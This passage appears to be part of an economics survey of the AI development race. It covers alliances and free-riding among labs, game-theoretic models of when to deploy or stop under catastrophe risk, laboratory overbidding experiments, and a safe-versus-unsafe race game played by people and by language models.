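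Limited budgets are one explanation for why alliances form despite free-riding. Konrad and Kovenock (2009) show in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints* that alliances can be worthwhile when the limits are intermediate. In *Collective Action and Intra-group Conflict with Fixed Budgets*, Konrad and Morath study groups whose members can use their resources for the group or for the fight inside it, but would otherwise waste them. Such groups often overcome free-riding. Chips that a lab already owns are closer to this case than money it could return to its investors. In *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances*, Konrad also considers contributions that make one another more useful, information shared between allies, and loyalty to the group.

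Alliances make more sense when the other side forms one too. Garfinkel (2002), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, argues that free-riding makes the overall conflict less intense, and that under reasonable conditions this is enough to keep alliances stable. Suppose four labs form two pairs, and the winning pair splits the $100 billion equally. Total spending falls from $75 billion to $25 billion, and each lab's average payoff rises from $6.25 billion to $18.75 billion. Even if the winning pair fought over the prize instead of splitting it, each lab would still average $9.4 billion.

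A lab that left its partner would at first do even better, getting $25 billion, because the pair that was still allied would stop competing. But that pair would then have good reason to split up too, and all four labs would be back at $6.25 billion each.

### Experiments with teams

In the laboratory, people free-ride much less than the theory predicts. Ke and colleagues ran their three-player contest with students in Munich. Theory predicted that two allies who would split the prize equally would together spend 11 percent of its value, against 22 percent for their rival. In the later rounds, the allies spent about 33 percent and the rival about 31 percent, so the two sides had nearly equal chances. (Some of the excess reflects a general tendency to overspend in laboratory contests.)

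The prospect of fighting each other over the prize should have cut the allies' combined spending to 4 percent, but it had no significant effect. However, 48 percent of the allies who expected this fight said they had tried to free-ride, compared with about 32 percent of those who would share the prize peacefully. After winning, former allies fought each other as hard as strangers did.

Sheremeta reviewed experiments on group contests and found that larger groups were more likely to win in every study that varied group size, even where theory favored the smaller group. In an experiment by Kugler and colleagues, a group of three competed against a group of five for a prize that the winning group shared equally. In theory, the smaller group should have won five times in eight, but the larger group won more often. Rewarding members in proportion to their contributions did raise effort, as predicted.

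Free-riding also depends on how members' contributions combine. When a team was only as good as its worst member, free-riding almost disappeared, because any member who slacked off brought down the whole team's result. When only the best member counted, the stronger players contributed most of the effort. An AI alliance could face both situations, since its secrets would be only as safe as its least secure lab, while a single lab might make the decisive discovery.

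Some remedies for free-riding made the conflict worse. Letting members punish free-riders or talk among themselves increased cooperation within groups, but it also increased what the groups spent competing with each other. Communication between opposing groups, by contrast, could reduce or end the conflict.

An alliance's strength also depends on who joins and on what terms. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that weakly motivated players had an incentive to join alliances and free-ride, so strongly motivated ones preferred to stand alone. Players who had chosen to ally did put in some extra effort, though. In another experiment, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that unequal shares made allies more likely to fight each other after a victory and weakened the alliance beforehand. Non-binding promises not to attack each other didn't make a peaceful settlement more likely.

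This is reason to doubt that free-riding would cripple an AI coalition. But the Munich students earned only about 14 euros each, and a government deciding whether to spend billions on a joint project would have far more to gain by letting its partners pay.

### Coalitions, joint projects and mergers in AI

No model from 2025 or 2026 seems to treat an AI coalition as a group whose members choose their own contributions. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China each as a single actor. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms and suggest that their results might also apply to the two countries. Kapelko comes closest by modeling pairs of labs that pool resources, but the labs split the gains equally and don't choose how much to contribute, so neither can free-ride.

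*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the view that a coalition of democracies should build superintelligence first to protect liberal democracy. Every member would enjoy that protection almost in full, so the main danger is that the United States would pay for nearly everything and its allies would add little. The allies would add more by supplying something the United States couldn't easily buy or build itself.

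*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership in which allies pool funding for very large computing clusters. Members would have to divide the computing time, which invites free-riding. Allocating part of it according to contributions would reduce free-riding but also speed up the race. In the example with four allies, moving from equal shares to the half-and-half rule raises the two sides' combined spending from $20 billion to $50 billion.

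A merger avoids the problem because one owner pays the whole bill and keeps the whole prize. (Divisions of a merged lab may still free-ride on each other, as Esteban and Ray note of organizations in general.) If labs A and B face lab C for a prize of $100 billion, their options compare as follows, in billions of dollars:

| What A and B do | A and B spend | C spends | Total | C's chance of winning | Average payoff to A and to B |
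|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compete separately** | 44 | 22 | 67 | 33% | 11.1 |
| **Merge** | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 12.5 |
| **Ally and split the prize** | 11 | 22 | 33 | 67% | 11.1 |
| **Ally and expect to fight over it** | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% | 3 |

The last row leaves out the $50 billion that A and B would spend fighting each other if they won.

Each step down the table slows the race but makes C more likely to win it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe were 10 percent if A or B won and 30 percent if C won, regardless of spending. The overall risk would rise from 17 percent with three separate labs to 20 percent if A and B merged and 23 percent if they formed an alliance that split the prize. If C were the more careful lab and the two figures were reversed, the same alliance would cut the risk from 23 to 17 percent.

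This calculation ignores the fact that slower progress can itself reduce the danger. In Gan's model, each lab races less hard when there are fewer labs, which favors mergers. The labs in that model are equal, though, and a merged lab would start with about twice its rival's computing power. A weak alliance could also slow the race without making it much safer if it left the lab most willing to cut corners in front.

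## When to deploy and when to stop

Labs compete over timing as well as effort. A lab with a working but risky system must decide whether to deploy it now or test it longer, and a lab that thinks the race has become too dangerous must decide whether to stop before the others do. Economists have two standard games for such choices: the preemption game, in which each side wants to act just before its rival, and the war of attrition, in which each side wants its rival to give up first.

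### Launching just before a rival

Suppose two labs are developing the same product, which will be at its best in a year. Launching first in month t is worth 100 − (12 − t)² billion dollars, and launching second is worth $36 billion whenever it happens. A lab without a rival would wait until month 12 and earn $100 billion, but a lab with a rival would launch earlier.

1. If A plans to launch in month 12, B does better by launching in month 11, which earns it 99 instead of 36.
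2. A then prefers month 10, which earns 96, B prefers month 9, and so on.
3. The process ends at month 4. Launching first is then worth 36, the same as launching second, so neither lab wants to go earlier.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption equalizes two firms' payoffs in this way. The lab that launches first gains nothing from being first, because the rush has used up its whole $64 billion advantage. The result does not generally extend to more than two firms. If a firm gains little enough by jumping ahead, both can also wait and adopt together at a late date. In the example, if a growing market meant that each lab would earn $105 billion from a joint launch in month 20, neither would want to launch alone, because that never earns more than $100 billion.

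### Waiting for a rival to quit

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, define the war of attrition by two conditions. A player always does better if its rival concedes first, but a player who has to concede first would rather do so early. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and economists have applied it to price wars and bargaining.

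Suppose two labs compete for $100 billion, and each pays $2 billion a month until one of them quits. Staying for another month is worthwhile if the rival has at least a 2 percent chance of quitting in that month. In one equilibrium, each lab quits at random with a 2 percent chance each month. On average, the first lab quits after 25 months, by which time the two have together spent $100 billion, the full value of the prize.

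Many other equilibria exist. If A is certain to stay for years, B quits at once and A wins at no cost. The random equilibria can also be counterintuitive when the labs differ, because the lab with more to gain tends to quit sooner. If the prize is worth 100 to A and 60 to B, A has to quit at a rate of 3.3 percent a month to keep B indifferent between staying and quitting, while B quits at only 2 percent a month. Predicting which lab will stop first therefore requires a further assumption about what each expects the other to do.

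*An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction* (Krishna and Morgan, 1997) treats the war of attrition as an auction in which each side bids the most it is prepared to spend before quitting. The losers pay their own bids, as in an all-pay auction, but the winner pays only the second-highest bid because its spending ends when its last rival quits. If A is prepared to spend 60 and B 40, A wins and both pay 40.

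This rule makes contestants willing to bid more. In the earlier example, where each lab privately knows its value and every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely, a lab with a value of 60 bids 18 in an all-pay auction. By Krishna and Morgan's formula, it would spend up to about 32 in a war of attrition. A lab with a value of 90 would spend up to 140, more than the prize is worth to it. It would go that far because it can't recover what it has already spent, so it weighs only the next expense against the chance that its rival is about to quit.

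The labs spend the same on average in the war of attrition and the all-pay auction if their values are unrelated. If their estimates tend to rise and fall together, as they might when both labs learn from the same published results, they spend at least as much on average in the war of attrition as in the all-pay auction, provided that the link between the estimates is not too strong.

### When a shared catastrophe cancels out

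*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, applies preemption to AGI. Two sides, such as the United States and China, could each deploy a system at a cost of I. With probability π the system is aligned and the side that deployed it gains V. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs each side D. More time for safety research raises π. If the loser gets nothing from a success, the payoffs are:

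- for the side that deploys, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other side, −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it disappears when a side compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. With V = 100, I = 20 and an 80 percent chance of success, the payoffs in billions of dollars are:

| Loss from a catastrophe | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff if the rival deploys first | Advantage of going first | Prize needed to break even |
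|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 40 | −20 | 60 | 50 |
| **500** | −40 | −100 | 60 | 150 |
| **1,000** | −140 | −200 | 60 | 275 |

Going first is better than going second for any prize above 25. In the middle row, if the prize is between 25 and 150, a side deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys. Tan calls this range the "suicide region." A larger catastrophe widens the range without deterring anyone. Nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

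### Testing the cancellation

The comparison assumes that if one side holds back, the other deploys at that same moment with the same risk. It leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. Suppose that both sides get 0 if they both wait, and that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first. With a loss of 500, one side's payoffs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
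| **Side waits** | 0 | −100 |
| **Side deploys** | −40 | −70 |

Each side does best by matching its rival, deploying if the rival deploys and waiting if the rival waits. A side that is unsure should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 57 percent likely to deploy. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000, that threshold would rise to 82 percent. So the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal to a side that thinks its rival might wait.

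Tan replies in effect that the race has already started, so a side should take its rival's acceleration as given. The paper contrasts this with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the choice before a race begins and finds that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain.

A stronger defense relies on preemption. If safety research continues, deploying will eventually be worth the risk. With a loss of 500, that happens when the system has an 87 percent chance of being safe. Each side expects the other to deploy at that point and wants to go slightly earlier, so the planned date gets earlier, as it did for the product launch. The risk of catastrophe doesn't discourage this, because it is almost the same whether one side deploys now or the other deploys a moment later. In this example, the date could move back to when the system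 has only a 20 percent chance of being safe.

That argument requires very fast reactions. Suppose the two sides can act only once a year, and a year of research raises the chance of success from 80 to 90 percent. With a loss of 1,000, a side that deploys now gets −140, while one that waits and lets its rival deploy next year gets −100, so waiting is better even though the rival wins. The cancellation is therefore correct for a side that is certain its rival is about to deploy, but it doesn't show that both sides must be in that position.

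The size of the catastrophe also matters again if one side thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a side gives its system an 80 percent chance of success and its rival's 70 percent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 500, deploying first is worth an extra 0.1 × 500 = 50, which Tan calls the "saviour premium." A larger catastrophe makes such a side more eager to deploy. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. By the same formula, a side that thought its rival's system was safer would have a reason to let the rival go first, but few developers seem to hold that view.

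### Liability, equal sharing and warning shots

Because the loss falls on both sides, Tan proposes an additional penalty that falls only on the side that deploys. A developer would put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond beforehand and lose it if the system proved unsafe. With S as the follower's share of the prize, a penalty of P raises the smallest prize worth rushing for to

[I + (1 − π)P] / [π(1 − 2S)].

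If the loser gets nothing and P is twice the loss D, this equals the prize at which deployment breaks even for the two sides combined. In the middle row of the earlier table, the penalty would be $1 trillion, and the smallest prize worth rushing for would rise from $25 billion to $275 billion.

Tan acknowledges that no developer could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still help. The sum needed is also smaller than this formula implies. In the equations, the penalty applies only when the system fails, but in the text, a developer would forfeit the money for any deployment without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. A penalty that always applies can be smaller than one that applies a fifth of the time, so in the example, $200 billion would have the same effect as $1 trillion.

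Sharing the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, reduces the advantage of going first. With a loss of 500, the follower would need about 45 percent of the prize to align private decisions with the two sides' combined interest. With equal shares, neither side wants to go first, however large the prize, because the leader still has to bear the deployment cost. The game then becomes a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to deploy. That might delay even a system worth deploying, but Tan regards extra delay as a useful margin for error.

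Some people hope that a smaller AI disaster would serve as a warning and lead to cooperation. Tan expects little effect unless the disaster also brings in liability or sharing, because a higher estimate of D doesn't change the advantage of going first. This seems too pessimistic, because a disaster would also be evidence that systems are less safe than their developers thought. If the estimated chance of success fell from 80 to 50 percent, the smallest prize worth rushing for would rise from 25 to 40. And if each side saw that the other was frightened, both might become less certain that the rival was about to deploy.

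### Stopping in full view

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at a fixed speed, and each can stop permanently at any time. A disaster can occur only while at least one firm is still advancing. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built, but its profits shrink if its rival continues.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has an upper limit. A firm that treats its rival's technology as fixed should stop once the danger of advancing outweighs the proportional gain in profit. At that point, either firm can safely stop first, because the other will see it and prefer to stop too. Knowing this, neither goes further. The race also has a lower limit, which is where a firm would stop if its rival's technology had stayed at its starting level.

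One of their examples uses the prize-sharing formula described earlier, in which the gain from advancing is β + γ/2 when the firms are level. With β at 30 percent a year and γ at 100 percent, the gain is 80 percent. The hazard rate starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year, compounded continuously.

| | Years of racing | Hazard rate at the end | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
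| **Best date for both to stop together** | 1.0 | 30% | 22% |
| **Lower limit** | 1.9 | 43% | 44% |
| **Upper limit** | 3.5 | 80% | 78% |

So even when the firms can see everything, they stop far too late for their own good. With these numbers, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which both firms continue to the upper limit. Stronger rivalry raises that limit. But when γ exceeds about 180 percent, one firm stops well before the other in this equilibrium, and the leader stops before reaching the limit.

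### Stopping when the rival may not notice

Next, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and remains exposed to disaster. In their example, profits grow by 50 percent a year from a firm's own progress and fall by 25 percent a year from its rival's, the hazard rate is 100 percent a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The value of each course of action, in years of current profit, is:

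| Course of action | Value |
|---|---|
| **Both stop now** | 10 |
| **Stop first; the rival notices after a month on average** | 9.1 |
| **Stop first; the rival notices after two years on average** | 3.2 |
| **Stop first; the rival never notices** | 0.7 |
| **Both race until disaster** | 1.2 |

If the average delay is more than 15 years, stopping first is worth less than racing, so endless racing, which makes disaster certain, is an equilibrium, though there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. Fifteen years is a very long time to keep a halt secret, so slow detection alone is unlikely to cause an endless race when the danger is this great.

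With faster detection, every equilibrium in this example ends in a stop, but each firm would rather stop second. This is a war of attrition, though usually a short one. If the average delay is a month, a firm that waits for its rival to stop gets 9.6 years of profit instead of 9.1. But each firm loses about 0.6 years of profit for every month that both hold out, so neither has reason to wait long.

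### Trust in the other side

The outlook is much worse if a firm suspects that its rival would never stop under any circumstances. In the same example, with an average detection delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

| Chance that the rival is rational | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| **Below 9%** | Both firms always race until disaster |
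| **9% to 17%** | Rational firms may stop at once or may never stop |
| **Above 17%** | Rational firms may stop at once, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust rises |

In the middle range, stopping together works, but neither firm will risk stopping on its own. Above that range, a firm gains by stopping first if it thinks its rival is likely enough to keep racing. If each firm gives the other a 50 percent chance of being rational, two rational firms race forever at most about 4 percent of the time.

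These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example that even a small chance of a joint halt is worth taking. If racing were less dangerous, the firms would need to trust each other more before they stopped. At a hazard rate of 60 percent a year instead of 100, they would race until disaster whenever they put the chance of a joint halt below about 38 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that better monitoring can backfire. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 percent. If detection takes more than 2.3 years, rational firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race, because each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If it takes less time than that, a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow quickly. A modest improvement in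 monitoring could therefore undo a fragile truce that a large improvement would secure.

These results depend on the danger ending when the firms stop. If existing systems remained dangerous, firms would compare the gain from advancing with the increase in risk, not its level. In the example with a gain of 80 percent, the upper limit would disappear. Firms that already faced a high risk of ruin would have less to protect, so greater danger could prolong the race.

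### Keeping pace with safety

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier," or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* studies when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

In this model, mentioned earlier, the firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while a safety threshold rises at a fraction g of full speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Suppose profits respond to progress as in the previous example, g is one half, and the hazard rate is the same at every level above the threshold. Two comparisons then set the boundaries between low, intermediate and high danger:

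1. If both firms go from half speed to full speed, their profits grow by an extra 12.5 percent a year. If the hazard rate is lower than that, racing is worth the risk to both, and no agreement to keep to the threshold lasts.
2. If only the leading firm speeds up, its profits grow by an extra 25 percent a year. If the hazard rate is higher than that, a leader at the threshold would slow down even against a rival that always raced, so unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium.

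At hazard rates between 12.5 and 25 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. At a hazard rate of 20 percent and a discount rate of 30 percent, pacing is worth 5.7 years of current profit to each firm and racing 4.0, but neither firm can get the better outcome by slowing down alone. Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the threshold rose at 90 percent of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 2.5 and 5 percent.

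The firms also can't put off the decision indefinitely. In the same example, if they are level and so far above the threshold that safety would need more than about 15 months to catch up, they keep racing even in the pacing equilibrium. They would give up too much growth in a pause that long, and the danger would continue throughout it.

Firms can enforce pacing by threatening to race forever if either one speeds up. The threat works only if they discover cheating soon enough. If each firm can hide its progress until deployment, the longest delay at which pacing survives in Fudenberg and Koh's model, with the same numbers, is:

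| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest delay before deployment |
|---|---|
| **13%** | 3 months |
| **15%** | 14 months |
| **20%** | 4.5 years |
| **25% or more** | Any length |

A few months of secrecy would therefore break an agreement if the danger were only just great enough to justify one.

### Why the predictions differ

The models differ mainly in what happens when one side holds back. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys anyway, so restraint gives up the prize without preventing the catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a rival that sees the other firm stop or slow down may do the same, so restraint can reduce the danger. When the rival never stops, *Racing to Ruin* gives a result like Tan's: a firm that is level with its rival always does better by racing, however high the hazard rate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a leader at the safety threshold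 can slow down and avoid danger until its rival catches up. If the hazard rate is high enough, this is worth doing even against a rival that always races.

The decision to deploy or stop also depends on the prize. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops keeps its existing business, and another month of progress would add only a little to its profits. In Tan's model, a single deployment decides the race and leaves the loser with nothing.

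AI development may begin as a repeated contest and end with something closer to Tan's single decisive move, the deployment of a system that would give its owner lasting dominance. While labs are still releasing one model after another, each can see roughly what its rivals have built and respond, which leaves room for pacing. Tan notes that monitoring would calm this early stage because a leader could see that it had time to be careful, but near the end the laggard could also see that it was about to lose. The laggard might then rush out an unsafe system, even if both sides had kept to a safe pace for years.

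## Overbidding in laboratory contests

Most of the models so far assume that contestants calculate well and care only about their own payoffs. Economists test those assumptions in laboratory contests, where they know the prize's exact value and can see every bid. Participants usually bid far more than the equilibrium amount, a pattern economists call overbidding.

### A typical experiment

Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, traces these experiments back to 1989, when Millner and Pratt had pairs of participants compete for $8. They gave each participant money to bid with, called an endowment, and changed the pairings from round to round. This was a Tullock contest with r = 1, so each participant should have bid $2. On average they bid significantly more, and individual bids varied widely.

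Sheremeta reviewed 30 such experiments with evenly matched contestants. In 28 of them, participants bid significantly more than the equilibrium amount, by 10 to 256 percent. The median was 72 percent. In some experiments the average participant lost money, although anyone could have avoided a loss by bidding nothing.

Overbidding tends to grow with the number of contestants. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues that Sheremeta describes, bids were 30 percent too high with two contestants and 230 percent too high with nine. As shares of the prize, total bids work out as follows:

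| Contestants | Total bids in equilibrium | Overbidding | Actual total bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| **4** | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| **9** | 89% | 230% | 293% |

### When the highest bid wins

In *All-pay auctions* (2006), Gneezy and Smorodinsky had 120 economics students bid in groups of 4, 8 or 12 for ten rounds. The prize in each round was 100 points, worth about $1.35. In equilibrium, a group's bids in a round should total 100 points on average and exceed 100 about half the time. The total exceeded 100 in 141 of the 150 rounds played across all groups. Only four students finished with a profit, of at most 19 points, and 102 lost money.

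Experience reduced overbidding but did not eliminate it. In the first round, total bids averaged 250 in groups of 4 and 490 in groups of 12. By the tenth round, they had fallen to 205 and 240, and group size no longer made a statistically significant difference. Many students in the larger groups had learned to stay out. About two-thirds of those in groups of 12 bid almost nothing in the last round, close to the 63 percent that equilibrium theory predicts, but the others bid far more than predicted.

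All-pay auctions with two bidders don't always produce overbidding, so these results apply better to a race among many labs than to one between two.

### Mistakes and large endowments

The equilibrium bid is hard to work out, and getting it wrong reduces expected profit only a little. Suppose four people compete for a prize of 120 in a Tullock contest with r = 1. In equilibrium, each bids 22.5 and expects a profit of 7.5. If one of them bids 45 instead, that person's chance of winning rises from 25 to 40 percent and their expected profit falls only to 3.

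Some economists model such errors with a quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better bids more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. If the endowment leaves much more room above the equilibrium bid than below it, mistakes raise the average bid. This would also explain why overbidding grows with the number of contestants, since the equilibrium bid falls as contestants are added, which leaves more room above it.

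Sheremeta tested this idea in the four-person contest by giving participants endowments of either 60 or 40. Someone who chose completely at random would bid 30 on average with the larger endowment and 20 with the smaller one. Participants bid 29.3 and 21.0 on average. Those with the smaller endowment therefore bid slightly less than the equilibrium. These results fit the theory of mistakes very well, although people may also spend more freely when they have more money.

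Sheremeta doubts that wrong guesses about rivals' bids explain overbidding. With two contestants they can't, because no guess about the rival's bid can justify bidding more than the equilibrium amount. In larger groups, a wrong guess can justify it. In the four-person contest, for example, someone who expected the others to bid only 10 each should bid 30, which is more than the equilibrium amount. But people also overbid in experiments where they see their rival's bid before choosing their own, and so don't have to guess.

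Price and Sheremeta found that participants bid less when they had earned their endowments, and less when they received the money a little at a time instead of all at once. The effect of the endowment's size is less certain. Chowdhury and Moffatt, in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, a comment on Sheremeta's review of the same title, note that the theory of mistakes predicts overbidding that rises with the endowment and then levels off. In a single experiment, Baik and colleagues found that overbidding rose and then fell as the endowment grew, which mistakes alone would not explain.

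### Joy of winning and relative payoffs

Some people seem to bid because they like to win. In a 2010 experiment, after 30 rounds of a four-person contest for a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked participants to bid for a prize of zero. More than 40 percent of them bid, even though they would have to pay their bids. Those who bid more for the zero prize also tended to bid more for the real one, though the correlation was only 0.31.

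If a contestant enjoys winning as much as receiving an extra sum w, the equilibrium bid is the same as for a prize worth w more. Joy of winning would therefore have to be worth 72 percent of the prize to explain the median overbidding of 72 percent by itself. The zero-prize test probably exaggerates joy of winning. Participants may have felt that the experimenter expected them to bid, and anyone who was confused could only err upward, because bids can't be negative.

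People may also care about doing better than their rivals. Suppose two people compete for $100 and each cares only about how much more they earn than the other. Winning then counts twice, because the winner gains $100 and the rival doesn't get it. Each bids $50 instead of $25, and together they spend the whole prize. Few people are that competitive, but Mago and colleagues estimated that 67 percent of their participants cared to some extent about coming out ahead, and that 51 percent enjoyed winning for its own sake. In another experiment in Sheremeta's review, people overbid less against a computer whose moves they knew in advance. Rivalry could explain this, but knowing the moves also made the problem easier.

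A tendency to overrate small chances is a weaker explanation for overbidding. Baharad and Nitzan calculate that it would raise bids for a $100 prize from about $6 to $7 with 15 contestants and cut them from $25 to $13 with two. But people usually overbid in two-person contests too.

### Sharing the prize and avoiding the contest

Contests with shared prizes offer another way to study the causes of overbidding. In the experiment described earlier, Cason and colleagues observed the most effort when the best performer was certain to win, as theory predicts. But participants also tried harder in a Tullock contest than when they shared the prize, even though the two have the same equilibrium. This left them with lower and more unequal payoffs.

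Dividing the prize could explain the difference in two ways. It removes the thrill of being the only winner, and it helps participants learn from experience. In a Tullock contest, a good bid often loses and a bad one often wins, whereas a participant who receives a share can see what each bid earned. An experiment by Subhasish Chowdhury and coauthors, which Sheremeta also reviews, supports the second explanation. With proportional prizes, bids moved toward the equilibrium over time. They came closer still when costs were convex, because convex costs make it more obvious that large bids are wasteful.

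Sharing the prize can increase total effort if people choose whether to compete. In an entry experiment, Cason and colleagues found that proportional prizes attracted more entrants, as expected, and produced more total achievement than a single prize.

Participants often avoid a contest if they can. When two contestants could talk, they usually agreed to bid almost nothing. Kimbrough and Sheremeta let one person pay the other not to compete, and participants learned to use such payments even without a binding contract. In related experiments, many pairs agreed to toss a coin instead of competing, including some in which one side was stronger and could have refused to accept the result. These experiments are encouraging for talks between AI labs, but a participant who broke a promise gained only a few dollars, while an AI lab that did so might gain a lasting advantage over everyone else.

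### An AI race with human players

The experiments discussed so far measure spending, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied corner-cutting in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other company.

In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied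 by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected more caution at 90 percent than at 60 but found no difference. The higher rate at 10 percent is weak evidence that people respond to danger, because the experimenters added that version later and recruited a different mix of people for it. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The differences in Unsafe choices were not statistically significant after adjustment for nationality and other characteristics. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either.

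The rules encourage the frequent Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90 percent, even though these choices look reckless. If both players always choose Safe in a nine-round race, they tie and each earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against such a rival earns 99 units on average, because finishing half a step ahead wins the whole prize and the risk of a setback is only 10 percent. As in an all-pay auction, even the smallest lead is enough to win. If both players choose Unsafe in every round, however, they average only about 7 units each.

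Participants' choices were most clearly associated with their rival's last move. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about twice as high after the rival had done so. The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again, though Unsafe choices also put players ahead, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they describe the results as associations, not causal effects.

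The game also exposes only the winner to a possible setback, while the loser keeps its earnings. The experiment therefore can't show how people behave when a rival's recklessness could ruin them too.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, with each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people. The models also responded very differently to the maximum risk:

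| Player | Unsafe at 10% risk | Unsafe at 60% risk | Unsafe at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People (from the second round)** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was more extreme, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but the rival's previous move, which was the best predictor of what people did next, was one of the worst predictors of what GPT-5.4-nano did.

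It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. Describing the company's executive as very fond of risk rather than very cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A researcher who used language models as stand-ins for executives would therefore get forecasts that varied with the model and the prompt.

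### From small stakes to boards and governments

These experiments pay participants a few dollars or pounds, and none of the contestants is a board or a government. Larger stakes should reduce simple mistakes. Doubling the equilibrium bid in the four-person contest costs a participant very little, but the same error would cost one of four labs competing for $100 billion an average of $3.75 billion, enough to justify a great deal of analysis. But a lab can't determine what AGI is worth through analysis, and if it overestimates the prize by half, it will overspend even if its calculations are perfect.

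Labs will also have less chance to learn than the students in the all-pay auction, who still bid more than twice the value of the prize after ten rounds of practice. There will be only one race to the first AGI, though competition over successive models gives labs some experience with smaller prizes.

Whether joy of winning matters in the AGI race depends on how it grows with the prize. If it is worth a fixed few dollars, it is irrelevant to a budget of billions, but if it grows with the importance of the contest, the prestige of building the first AGI could add a lot to what executives are willing to spend. Sheremeta treats the relationship as an open question.

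Executives mostly spend investors' money, and governments spend taxpayers'. Both resemble participants who bid with money the experimenter gave them more than participants who bid with money they had earned, which suggests that overbidding could persist at high stakes. Investors who release money in stages might restrain it, as smaller and more frequent payments did in the laboratory. Fear of losses also works against overbidding. People who particularly dislike losing money bid less in contests, and a lab that could go bankrupt has more to fear than a student who could lose a few dollars.

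Evidence from outside the laboratory is hard to interpret. Gneezy and Smorodinsky cite Anne Krueger's 1974 estimate that price and quantity controls cost India about 7 percent of its national product. Even a cost that large doesn't show that firms spent more than the favors they sought were worth.

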